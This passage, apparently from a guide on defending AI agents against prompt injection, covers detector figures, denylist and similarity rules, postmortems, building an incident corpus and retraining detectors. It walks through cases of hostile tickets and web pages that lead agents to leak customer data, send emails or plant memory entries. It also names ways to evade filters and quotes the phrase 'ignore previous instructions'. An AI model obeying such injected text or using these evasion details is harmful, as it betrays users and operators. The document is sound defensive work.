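Published measurements vary widely, partly because the tests differ. In the rows from Xu and colleagues below, every attack succeeded without a defence, so the share that succeeded with the filter is also the share the filter missed.

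| Screening method | Tested on | Attacks missed | Harmless cases blocked or downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter (Xu and colleagues) | Web pages stored as memories | 69% | 1.5% |
| Prompt-injection filter (Xu and colleagues) | Web pages stored as memories | 61% | 1.5% |
| Content filter (Xu and colleagues) | Memories from agents' task records | 52% | 23% |
| Comparison with the user's real messages (Dabirsiaghi) | Summaries by coding agents | 23% | 2% |

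The web-page test ran the filters on the stored text of 3,680 pages, some hostile and some harmless. The filters would probably do worse on summaries. On a small set of summaries of attacks designed to evade defences, the prompt-injection filter and the content filter each let through as many attacks as got through with no filter.

Dabirsiaghi's check did better because it used information that the summary had lost. The software still has the user's actual messages, so it can compare them with every statement the summary attributes to the user. It relabels any statement it can't match as unattributed. An operator could apply the same check to memory entries that supposedly record an employee's instructions.

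*OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, a page by the security vendor Kiteworks, reports much better figures for OWASP's tool, with 92.5 per cent recall and no false alarms. Kiteworks concludes that the tool never blocks legitimate entries, which no finite test can show. Recall on direct injection phrases is also weak evidence of how well the tool catches entries like the refund note.

Hostile entries that a filter misses accumulate because they stay in memory. Suppose one hostile entry a week reaches the invented operator's memory filter. If the filter misses 61 per cent of these entries, about 32 will get through in a year, compared with about four if it misses 7.5 per cent. With the weaker filter, deleting entries from outside sources after 30 days would leave two or three hostile entries in memory at any time, provided that summaries expire along with the entries they came from.

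## Denylists and temporary blocking rules

Cleaning the memory of the furniture company's agent does not stop the stranger from filing the same ticket again. Until the operator has a better detector, it can add details of the attack to a denylist, a list of sources, strings or patterns that the scaffolding blocks automatically. A rule takes minutes to write and can catch text that the detector scores too low, such as the 08:41 tool result. But a hasty rule can also block honest customers, and somebody has to remember to remove it.

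### What a rule can match

| Feature | How the match works | What the attacker must do to avoid it | Harmless traffic it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Software compares the text's hash with a stored one | Change one character | Almost none |
| Document identifier | The scaffolding withholds ticket 4471 | File the ticket again | Only that document |
| Domain or address | Software checks links, senders and recipients against a list | Register a new domain or mailbox | Little for the attacker's own domain, a great deal for a shared mail service |
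| Account | Software looks up who sent the text | Open another account, which is easy on a public form and hard inside a tenant | Everything else that account sends |
| Tool version | The scaffolding refuses to load a listed release | Publish a new release | All work that depends on the old one |
| Written pattern | Software searches for a phrase and its common variants | Use a synonym | Text that discusses attacks or happens to use the phrase |
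| Similarity | Software compares the text's meaning with stored attacks | Reword thoroughly or add padding | Text on the same subject |

The best features to block are those the attack needs to succeed. The stranger can reword the paragraph in a minute, but still needs a mailbox to receive the customer list and an account to receive the refunds. The operator should therefore start by blocking all emails to that mailbox and all refunds to that account, for every tenant. These rules work however the instruction reaches the model, even if it comes from a memory entry that nobody has found, and they block almost no legitimate emails or refunds.

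For incoming text, whether to block a text pattern or a domain depends on what the attacker repeats. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for known injection phrases and found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the confirmed injections. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, so blocking each host would be impractical, but a single text pattern could catch it. Another appeared 550 times on a single host, where one domain rule would be enough.

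### Written patterns

Software should undo simple disguises before it searches for a blocked phrase. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a framework that converts variant characters to a standard form, collapses extra spaces, and decodes text in Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an engine that checks 93 patterns against four versions of every text. The same cleaning helps with exact matches, because an extra space doesn't change the hash of the cleaned text.

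Synonyms are hard for denylists to catch. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested three open-source detectors on 11,000 typed prompts that trick an assistant into revealing its instructions. Vigil's written patterns caught 25 per cent of the attacks and Rebuff's phrase matching caught 33 per cent, while the third detector, LLM Guard, uses only a trained classifier. Both matching methods look mainly for variants of "ignore previous instructions". Seven of the eleven kinds of attack contained such an order, but four of those seven disguised it by replacing letters with digits and symbols. Some undisguised orders got through because they used the verb "disobey".

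Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports similar gaps in prompt-shield, the author's own open-source detector. Its patterns caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from an email-hijacking contest, 17 of 35 from AgentDojo, and 1 of 60 from a collection of mostly reworded attacks. On three outside benchmarks with 8,276 attacks, the patterns caught about 99 per cent of attempts to steal data and 92 per cent of explicit orders to ignore instructions, but only about 37 per cent of instructions that read like ordinary requests.

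Patterns also match harmless text, as Google's search for injections showed. Of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, only 12,075, or 43 per cent, were real injections. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) lists "no action required" among its ten patterns. The phrase is a sensible pattern for a system that classifies network traffic, but it appears in ordinary support-desk emails every day.

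### Similarity to stored attacks

A similarity rule converts each text to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *v*(*x*) is the vector of a new text and *v*(*a*) that of a stored attack, their cosine similarity is

cos(*x*, *a*) = *v*(*x*) · *v*(*a*) ÷ (|*v*(*x*)| × |*v*(*a*)|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of zero. With stored attacks *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a threshold *τ*, the rule is

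block *x* if the largest of cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₙ) exceeds *τ*.

Suppose the operator stores the 60-word paragraph from tenant A's flagged tickets. It tests the rule on 50 rewordings and on past harmless traffic, with these invented results:

| Threshold *τ* | Rewordings caught, of 50 | Harmless segments blocked a day, all traffic | Harmless segments blocked a day, tenant A's tickets only |
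|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 41 | 150 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 46 | 1,500 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 catches twelve more rewordings. It also causes 130 more false halts a day across all traffic, but only about eight in tenant A's 12,000 daily ticket segments. A rule with a narrow scope can therefore use a lower threshold. The last column is based on the assumption that false matches are spread evenly. The real number would probably be higher, because tickets about refunds resemble a hostile paragraph about refunds.

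In Gakh and Bahsi's test, Vigil and Rebuff both worked best with a similarity threshold of about 0.83. Vigil's rule caught 86 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.0 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Rebuff's caught 87.5 per cent and flagged 0.7 per cent. The products' default thresholds caused many more false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi chose their thresholds using the same prompts they tested on, so the results somewhat overstate how well the rules perform.

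When Gakh and Bahsi added examples to Rebuff's store that used digits and symbols in place of letters, its recall on the plain version of that disguise rose from 72 to nearly 100 per cent. Recall on attacks padded with long runs of repeated characters rose only from 71 to 76 per cent. Overall recall reached 93 per cent, but Rebuff also flagged 0.6 per cent of harmless prompts. At that rate, the invented operator would get 1,200 false halts a day, six times as many as its detector causes.

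Ordinary text can also hide an attack from the comparison. A hostile paragraph in a 2,000-word tool result has little effect on the whole result's embedding vector, so the operator should compare shorter passages. Each extra passage adds another chance of a false match, and the operator's test must account for this.

### Giving each rule an owner and an end date

A rule needs a record that lets someone who was not there judge whether it should still exist. This invented one covers the attack on tenant A:

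| Field | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Match | Similarity above 0.85 to the shared 60-word paragraph |
| Scope | Tenant A's tickets from the import connector |
| Response | Withhold the ticket and leave a notice |
| Owner | A named responder |
| Reason | The incident number and a confirmed copy of the text |
| Test | 270 harmless matches in 360,000 past segments, or nine a day |
| Expiry | After 14 days, unless the owner renews it |

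The operator can run the test on its stored traffic. Thirty days of logs contain six million segments. If a rule matches none of them, its true rate of false matches is probably below one in two million, or one every ten days, as long as traffic stays much the same. Somebody should read any matches before counting them as false, because the detector misses about four attacks a day, or about 120 in a month of supposedly harmless traffic.

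CloneGuard is a tool that protects coding agents. Its developers ran such a test on one rule, using 208,127 recorded sessions, and report a false-positive rate of 0.0024 per cent (five sessions). By default, CloneGuard only reports a match, and its users decide which rules should block. The operator cannot wait a week in report-only mode while hostile tickets are arriving, but it can test the rule on old traffic within minutes, then block matches in tenant A's tickets and only report them elsewhere.

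A match can also trigger a milder response than blocking. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes three responses, chosen by the confidence of the match: letting the text through with a warning for later checks, replacing the matching passage with a placeholder, or rejecting the whole input.

Blocking rules need expiry dates because their false matches add up. If the operator writes five rules a week and each causes one false halt a day, after a year it will have 260 rules causing 260 extra false halts a day, more than its detector causes. With a 14-day limit, only ten rules are active at once. When a rule expires, its owner should review its recent matches and either renew it or leave it in report-only mode for a month, in case the attacker comes back. A ban on a malicious release such as postmark-mcp 1.0.16 can be permanent, since nobody has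 a legitimate use for it, but bans on domains and email addresses should expire because these can change hands.

Some rules can expire automatically. Munirathinam describes a tracker in prompt-shield that counts, for each source, the texts that score just below the blocking threshold. In a test with a threshold of 0.70, one source sent ten texts that scored 0.65. The software then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked its eleventh text, which scored 0.63, but let through a text with the same score from another source. The threshold returns to normal after a period without near misses. The tracker would suit the employee login that sends sixty variations in an evening, but an integration test with eleven texts does not show how often it would penalise honest users.

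### From self-updating stores to shared rules

Rebuff, which dates from 2023, could add new attacks to its own store. It placed a random string, called a canary word, in the assistant's hidden instructions. If the string appeared in a reply, the user had probably extracted the instructions, and Rebuff could store that user's prompt as an attack. Each successful attack it detected would then make the next one harder. In Gakh and Bahsi's test, however, the canary check as supplied caught at most 1 per cent of any kind of attack, so Rebuff would have added almost nothing to its store. When they added a line explaining the string to the model, the check caught 41 to 94 per cent, depending on the kind of attack.

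By default, Vigil raised an alarm only if its written patterns, trained classifier and similarity check all fired together, and it could then add the prompt to its store. The store would therefore gain mainly attacks that resembled those already in it. Gakh and Bahsi switched off updating in both Vigil and Rebuff, so their results do not measure how well it worked in either product. Rebuff's developers archived the project in May 2025, according to Munirathinam.

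The two products also show how the rule for combining checks affects results. Under its recommended policy in the test, Vigil raised an alarm when its classifier and similarity check both flagged a prompt, or when a written pattern matched. It caught 84 per cent of attacks and raised no false alarms. Rebuff, with its canary check repaired, raised an alarm on any single match. It caught 98 per cent of attacks and flagged 3.4 per cent of harmless prompts.

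More recent projects let people write and share such combinations. NOVA, an open-source rule format still in beta, borrows its layout from YARA, which security teams have long used to recognise malware. A NOVA rule can contain exact phrases, a description with a similarity threshold, and a question for a language model. A final condition sets which of these must match. For the stranger's ticket, a rule could require either the refund account number or both a close match to "email a customer list to an outside auditor" and a positive answer from the model. The example rule on NOVA's page joins all its parts with "or", which catches more attacks but also adds the false alarms from every part.

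Nova Hunting, the project behind the format, maintains a public collection of rules and a scanner for MCP servers, and links to PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts. dogesec, which makes threat-intelligence software, puts whole NOVA rules into STIX, a standard format for exchanging signs of an attack. dogesec argues that sharing only a prompt's literal text is brittle, and the results for written patterns support this.

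Pipelock distributes signed, versioned bundles of rules and labels each rule as stable or experimental. Its official community bundle has 18 stable rules and 10 experimental ones. A signature proves who published a bundle and that nobody has altered it, but an operator still has to test the rules on its own traffic.

There is little evidence on how well these shared rules work. Nova Hunting's project page gives no detection rates. *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules* (Nabeel, 2026) presented SCIARA, a similar format from Palo Alto Networks. According to a summary of the talk, SCIARA can check millions of web addresses a day at almost 99 per cent lower cost than sending each one to a language model. That saving is useful if the figure is right, but it does not show how many attacks the rules miss.

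### AIR, which writes new rules after an incident

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, automate the whole sequence from detection to a new blocking rule. AIR stands for Agent Incident Response. Its rules are mostly plain English and have three parts: a trigger, a check and a remedy. One example deals with an agent that copies a password file into an unprotected folder:

1. The trigger names a tool, here the one that runs Python code. AIR evaluates the rule only after the agent has used that tool.
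2. The check describes the incident: a sensitive file is now in an unprotected directory. The agent itself decides whether this is true, using the latest result, recent context and the current state of its environment.
3. The remedy tells the agent to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task.
4. The agent writes a guardrail, which is a new rule about plans. In the example it blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. AIR checks later plans against it before any tool runs.

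Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on a code agent that ran risky programming tasks, an embodied agent that handled objects in a simulated home, and a computer-use agent that worked in a web browser. Developers wrote the rules for the main test, and people judged the outcomes. The percentages below are shares of the incidents that occurred, because many risky tasks ended harmlessly when the agent refused or failed.

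| | Code agent | Embodied agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 95.6% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contained and repaired | All 122 that were repairable | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| Guardrail prevented a repeat | 94.4% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Detected with model-written rules, in a separate run | 84.6% | 96.0% | 88.6% |

The rates for developers' rules are all above 90 per cent, but the developers wrote those rules from the test sets' lists of risks. An operator would have to write rules without knowing what the next incident will look like.

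The written remedy helped. Without it, the agents had to work out their own repairs, and their success rate on detected incidents fell from 92 to 81 per cent in the simulated home and from 98 to 77 per cent in the browser.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of tasks three times and let AIR add or refine guardrails after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the embodied agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the computer-use agent. The final sets had only 6 to 11 guardrails each, so one guardrail often covered several tasks. Because the tasks were the same each time, the results are stronger evidence that AIR prevents repeat incidents than that it protects against new attacks.

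AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the agent failed to complete 27 of the 35 browser tasks among them. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3.5 per cent, which would mean 350 false alarms in the invented operator's 10,000 daily runs. Xiao and colleagues report no false-alarm test for the code agent. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

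For the last row of the table, GPT-5 wrote the rules after seeing three developers' examples and some risky tasks from the same test sets, and nobody corrected them. The rules did almost as well in the simulated home but missed many more incidents with the code agent. Some were too narrow, such as a rule about metal forks in microwaves that ignored other metal objects. Others were too vague or required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend human review.

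Rules written by a model can also be far too broad for a support desk. One such rule listed in *AgentWatcher* (2026) treats "excessive or irrelevant detail" that distracts the model as a sign of injection, and many honest complaints about sofas would match it.

AIR's tests had no category for prompt injection. The closest categories were phishing pages, phishing emails and "Induced Text", which together made up 25 of the 757 incidents. AIR detected 23 of those 25. In the paper's phishing example, the user tells the agent to open the email and follow its instructions, whereas an injection usually makes the agent do something the user did not ask for.

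AIR also has two weaknesses against injection. The agent judges and repairs its own incident while the attacker's text may still be in its context, and AIR checks for an incident only after each step, so the 08:41 email would already have been sent. AIR's most useful idea for the invented operator is the guardrail, provided a separate model drafts it, a person reviews it, and the operator tests it like any other rule.

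### Blocking a tenant that only relayed the text

An operator that blocks whoever delivered a hostile text may punish someone who did not write it. In Khodayari and colleagues' Common Crawl data, website owners had placed the injections on 179 of 285 hosts. On the other 106, or 37 per cent, the text came from outsiders, such as people posting job advertisements or comments. That share could well be higher for a support agent, since strangers write much of what it reads.

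If hostile tickets from three outside addresses cause 148 of the connector's 150 halts, all in tenant A, blocking the whole tenant would remove 30,000 segments a day, about 200 for every halt. Blocking only those addresses would do far less damage. If the attacker keeps changing addresses, the operator can hold all tickets from the public form for review while tenant A's employees continue to use the agent for everything else.

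The operator should therefore apply rules to the writer of a text whenever it can identify one. A block on a whole tenant should need a second person's approval and expire within hours, and someone should phone the tenant before it starts. Such a block makes sense mainly when several of the tenant's logins are sending the attacks, or when the operator cannot separate the hostile traffic from the rest.

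### Attackers who trigger halts on purpose

An attacker can disrupt a tenant without hijacking its agent by getting the agent to read a sentence that reliably sets off the detector. Many articles about prompt injection contain such a sentence. Suppose a stranger puts one in a ticket to the furniture company, whose employees ask for a summary of open tickets 40 times a day. If the detector fires and stops the whole run each time, that ticket causes 40 failed summaries a day until somebody removes it.

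The best remedy is for the operator to screen each ticket separately and withhold only the flagged one, so that employees still get a summary of the others. Separate screening would also have helped to catch the 08:41 attack, in which eleven harmless tickets diluted the hostile paragraph. Once a ticket is flagged, the scaffolding can store its hash and withhold it next time without raising another alert, so responders get one alert instead of 40.

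Attackers can also try to get innocent people blocked. They can forge the sender address on an email, so the operator should block a sender only if the mail system has verified the address. They can also surround a hostile sentence with the furniture company's standard returns policy. If a self-updating store of attack text saves the whole message, it may block later tickets that quote the policy. The operator should store only the hostile passage, and only after a person has confirmed that it is hostile.

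Attackers could exploit automatic tightening in a similar way. If prompt-shield's tracker treated a whole tenant as one source, ten borderline messages sent through a complaint form could lower the threshold for everybody at that tenant. The tracker should count borderline messages separately for each outside sender.

Finally, the operator can limit how much a rule may block, for example 1 per cent of a tenant's segments in an hour. When a rule reaches the limit, the software should alert the rule's owner and let the withheld text through, but require human approval before any run that reads the text sends an outside email or issues a refund. If the software only switched the rule off, an attacker could reach the limit with harmless decoys and then send the real attack.

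## Postmortems, incident examples and detector updates

A denylist rule blocks one mailbox or one paragraph, but the next attacker will use others. To stop later attacks, the operator has to find out why its defences failed and turn the incident into examples that improve the detector. This starts with a postmortem, a written review of what happened. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends doing it within one to two weeks of resolving the incident, with people from several teams, and looking for faults in the system instead of someone to blame.

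### What the postmortem contains

The Coalition advises teams to document the timeline from detection to resolution. For the furniture company, that timeline would start at 09:14 and leave out the run that did the damage, so it is better to start when the hostile text arrived. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:20, the day before | A stranger files ticket 4471 |
| 08:41 | The agent reads twelve tickets as one segment, which scores 0.62, and emails the refund list |
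| 08:43 | The agent saves the refund note |
| 09:14 | The agent fetches ticket 4471 alone, which scores 0.93, and the scaffolding stops the run |
| 09:50 | The team confirms that customer data has left |
| 10:05 | The operator blocks the stranger's mailbox and quarantines the company's memory namespace |

The timeline shows that the refund note was within reach of other runs for 82 minutes.

The two scores suggest that the harmless tickets diluted the hostile one, so the fault was probably in how the scaffolding divided the text. The team can test this by rescoring the twelve tickets one at a time. If only ticket 4471 exceeds the threshold of 0.80, the team can fix the problem with a small change to the scaffolding instead of retraining the detector, which would be slow and might not work.

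The team also needs to know why nothing else stopped the attack. The agent could email any outside address, and it could turn a stranger's text into a memory entry that looked like company policy. Both faults are design flaws, which the Coalition separates from badly implemented controls, operational failures and novel attack techniques. The attack used an old technique, which is a weaker reason to retrain than a novel one would be.

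Each action needs an owner, a deadline and a way to tell that it is finished. "Improve detection" has none of these.

| Action | Owner | Deadline | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen each ticket separately | Scaffolding engineer | 3 days | The detector fires on the stored 08:41 tickets |
| Hold emails to new outside addresses if the run has read a public ticket | Owner of the email tool | 1 week | A replay with fake tools ends in a request for approval |
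| Add the incident to the corpus | Head of detection | 2 weeks | A second reviewer agrees with the labels |
| Record the source of every memory entry | Memory engineer | 1 month | A test entry leads back to its ticket |

### What one incident adds to the corpus

The incident corpus is the operator's labelled collection of attack texts and false alarms from past incidents. The furniture company's case supplies four entries: ticket 4471 on its own, the twelve-ticket result that the detector missed, the refund note, and the call that emailed the list. The second entry might look like this.

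| Field | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Text | The 60-word notice to automated assistants, with a fictional address and account number |
| Surrounding context | Eleven harmless tickets from the same tool result, rewritten with fictional customers |
| Source type | Tool result, originally from a public complaint form |
| Incident and date | Incident number, and the day the ticket arrived |
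| Label | Attack |
| Reviewers | Two named people |
| Detector result | Version 3.2, score 0.62, missed |
| Outcome | The agent emailed customer records and saved a memory entry |
| Permitted use | Training and testing for all tenants, no publication |

The label is separate from the outcome because a failed attack is still an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which compares detectors that read a model's internal signals, uses 2,000 attacks per model. 800 succeeded against a Qwen model and 569 against a Gemma model. A model did not count as hijacked if it only quoted, translated or warned about the injected text. An operator that kept only successful attacks would discard most of such a collection, including texts that might succeed later.

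A model that can recognise an attack may also still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models carry out tasks on web pages containing injections, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate test. A postmortem that only checks whether the model can recognise the injection would therefore miss the failure.

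False alarms belong in the corpus as harmless examples, each with a full entry that includes the detector's score. Retraining the detector only on attacks makes it flag anything that resembles one.

The most useful harmless example is a clean twin, a copy of the attacked text with only the injection removed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could pass standard tests by tracking how far the conversation had gone and how much text the agent had just read. Training with clean twins and harmless look-alikes removed most of this shortcut in applications included in the training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed lower, but the detection rate depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

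A corpus built only from halts would contain few missed attacks, which are the most useful examples for improving the detector. A later check can supply some of them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts users write to get a model to break its developer's rules), stores any prompt that its input check missed but its output check caught. The support agent's operator could do the same whenever the agent's limit on outside emails stops a run in which the detector gave every text a low score.

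A second method looks for unfamiliar text. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail (a detector that screens conversations for jailbreaks and harmful content) made by the Chinese company Sangfor. Their software compares each conversation *x* with its ten nearest training examples *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ and calculates

novelty of *x* = the average of 1 − cos(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

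It keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data, groups similar ones, and sends groups of 30 or more to a person. This can reveal a new kind of request that many users make, but a single hostile ticket would never form a group of 30.

### Cleaning the examples and making variants

Raw incident text needs a lot of work before it can be used for training. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the rest contained phrases typical of attacks.

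| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate pages | 1,152,315 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Keep pages that win at least four of six votes from three language models | 58,036 |
| Replace names and other sensitive details, then review | 48,092 |
| Check that the injection survives in every page format | 33,561 |
| Final checks on privacy, dates and page structure | 32,187 |

At most about 11 per cent of the pages the classifier flagged could have contained an injection, even if it had flagged every page that passed the vote. The voting models make mistakes too, but the figure is close to the invented operator's precision of 7 per cent and shows that false alarms can make up most of a real collection.

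Chen and colleagues masked personal data, then replaced it with fictional equivalents, such as an invented name for a real one, and left the injection unchanged. They discarded injections that contained third parties' private information. Fictional details are better than blanks because the detector may learn that a blank means an attack if only the attack examples contain blanks. The operator should therefore replace personal data in harmless examples in the same way.

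A support desk needs to filter near-duplicates as well as exact duplicates from its detector's training data. If 132 tickets contain the same paragraph with different greetings, their hashes all differ, and a detector trained on all of them would overfit to that paragraph. The operator can find the copies with the containment measure it used to trace them, keep a few, and record how many there were.

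Variants of a known attack are more useful for training a detector than repeated copies of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to summarise the strategy of a known jailbreak and then write a new one in the same style for a different harmful purpose. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. With their best method, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time when they trained the detector on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3 per cent when they trained it on the full set of variants.

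The Sangfor software uses at least 30 examples of a new threat to write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, the software also applies it to harmless requests so that the guardrail does not treat all classical Chinese as dangerous. For ticket 4471, the operator could generate harmless notices in the same official tone, such as a reminder to staff that the warehouse closes on Friday.

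Generated examples need checking because a language model may weaken an attack until it no longer contains an instruction, or put a real instruction in an example meant to be harmless. Ming and colleagues' software checks every label against a description of the threat and sends failed examples back for rewriting. A human reviewer should still read a sample.

### Splitting by incident and date

The operator trains the detector on one part of the corpus and tests it on another. A random split can put closely related examples in both parts, which makes the test results misleading. If 106 of the 132 near-identical tickets go into training and 26 into testing, the detector will probably catch all 26, but this would only show that it can recognize a paragraph it was trained on. All the copies, variants and clean twins from an incident should go in the same part.

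The test incidents should also be later than the training incidents, because the detector has to catch attacks nobody has seen yet. For example, a team could train on incidents up to August and test on those from September. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) cites long-term evaluations in which changing attacks substantially weakened jailbreak detectors, and a random split would hide that decline.

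Public data can also leak between training sets and benchmarks. Liu checked published training sets for copied benchmark material by searching for the first 80 characters of each attack and the first 120 characters of each clean context, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. An operator can run the same search on its own corpus in minutes, though it would miss reworded copies.

### Retraining or moving the threshold

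The detector's scores for missed attacks show which kind of update is likely to help. If recent missed attacks scored between 0.70 and 0.79, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 would catch them but also cause more false alarms. If they scored 0.10, like ordinary tickets, no reasonable threshold will separate them from those tickets, and the detector needs retraining.

Retraining on clean twins can teach the detector to compare each pair as well as to classify each text. Chen and colleagues minimise

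½ × (error on *x*⁺ + error on *x*⁻) + *λ* × softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)),

where *x*⁺ is the attacked page, *x*⁻ is its clean twin and *f* is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. The last term is large when the attacked page fails to outscore its twin by the margin *m*. Softplus is a smooth function that stays close to zero when its input is well below zero, and *λ* sets how much the comparison matters. Since the twins share everything except the injection, the detector can't reduce this term by learning the page's topic.

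Training a detector only on its mistakes works poorly. The Sangfor guardrail had caught only 43 per cent of harmful requests about gambling, so most of the difficult examples were harmful. A version trained only on difficult examples flagged 8.8 per cent of harmless texts. When Ming and colleagues added some easy examples, mostly harmless ones, that rate fell to 1.5 per cent and the guardrail also caught more of the harmful requests.

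Two versions of a detector are hard to compare if both error rates have changed. Peng and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold of their retrained detector to keep the original refusal rate. The threshold should also come from a third set of examples, separate from the training and test data, as Shire and Kim's thresholds did.

### Old incidents as regression tests

A regression test checks that a new version still does what the old one did. The operator runs every past incident through the new detector and lists the attacks that the old detector caught and the new one misses. The operator also reruns past false alarms and lists any that had been fixed but now recur.

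Ming and colleagues use F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), to decide what to do with an update. It can go live if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the software generates new data. Updates in between get further training.

The rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up. Six updates that each lost four points would all pass, but together they would lose 24. Old scores hardly moved at Sangfor, but comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents this kind of decline. Munirathinam's prompt-shield includes a locked baseline for testing each new detector. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test set, so an operator should set separate limits for recall and the false-positive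 rate.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

The new detector then runs alongside the live one and scores the same segments, but its verdicts cannot stop the agent. Suppose the update raises the invented operator's recall from 80 to 90 per cent and its false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. The new detector would flag about 318 segments a day, compared with 216 for the live one, and the difference would be clear within a day or two. Responders should read the segments on which the two detectors disagree, since these show which customers and subjects the update would affect.

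The operator needs test attacks to confirm the improvement in recall. In live traffic, two additional attacks a day are too few, and nobody knows how many attacks both detectors missed. With 50 test attacks, a detector with 80 per cent recall would catch 40 and one with 90 per cent would catch 45, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. With 200 attacks from separate incidents, the figures are 160 and 180, about 2.8 standard errors apart. Running both versions on the same attacks makes the comparison more sensitive.

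The operator should release the new version in stages, like those for restoring a tool, because a silent run does not show what happens when the detector actually stops work. The operator watches for retries, unfinished tasks and complaints, and keeps the old version ready to switch back. It also has to reset its alert baseline, or the expected 318 halts a day would exceed the old alarm limit of 304 and look like an attack.

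### Two more attacks, a hundred more false halts

| | Current detector | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 20 a day | 16 | 18 |
| Attacks missed | 4 | 2 |
| False halts a day | 200 | 300 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 5.7% |

The update halves the number of missed attacks but adds 50 false halts for each additional attack it catches. It would falsely halt about one run in 33, compared with one in 50 now.

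Let *L* be the average loss from a missed attack and *c* the cost of a false halt. The update is worthwhile when 2*L* > 100*c*, or *L* > 50*c*. If a false halt costs £3 in employees' and responders' time, a missed attack must cost more than £150 on average. Most missed attacks do no damage. If one in twenty succeeds, a successful attack must cost more than £3,000 on average. Leaking a customer list by email could easily cost that much, so the update looks worthwhile for the support agent.

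The operator can often get most of the benefit with fewer false halts. If a quarter of its runs can send outside emails or issue refunds, it could use the update only in those runs and accept about 25 more false halts a day. In the other runs, it could send the update's additional flags to a slower second check before halting anything. Screening tickets separately and restricting outside emails may also give more protection than the update.

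During a campaign with 200 hostile segments a day, the same update catches 20 more attacks for the same hundred false halts, so there are only five false halts for each additional attack caught. Operators could prepare a stricter setting for such days and switch back afterwards.

### How well quick updates have worked

*Rapid Response*, a paper on jailbreaks, is the best-known test of updating a detector from a few examples. Peng and colleagues used six strategies to attack GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a detector that screened the user's input. They gave the detectors one or more examples of each strategy, then tested them on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions they had not seen. For example, one strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher, and its altered version used Morse code.

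The study compared five methods, including written patterns and a classifier based on text embeddings. Retraining the detector worked best. After one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6 per cent and that of altered attacks by 93.6 per cent. Written patterns did nearly as well on similar attacks but much worse on altered ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the training and test requests came from the same public collection of chats, which made it easier to keep the increase small.

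Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that someone notices successful attacks soon after they happen, but the furniture company's operator did so only by luck. They also warn that quick updates may not be enough when one successful attack can cause serious harm, and that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

OpenAI tries to find attacks on its browser agent before outsiders use them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. One injection it found was an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The agent did so,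 although the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

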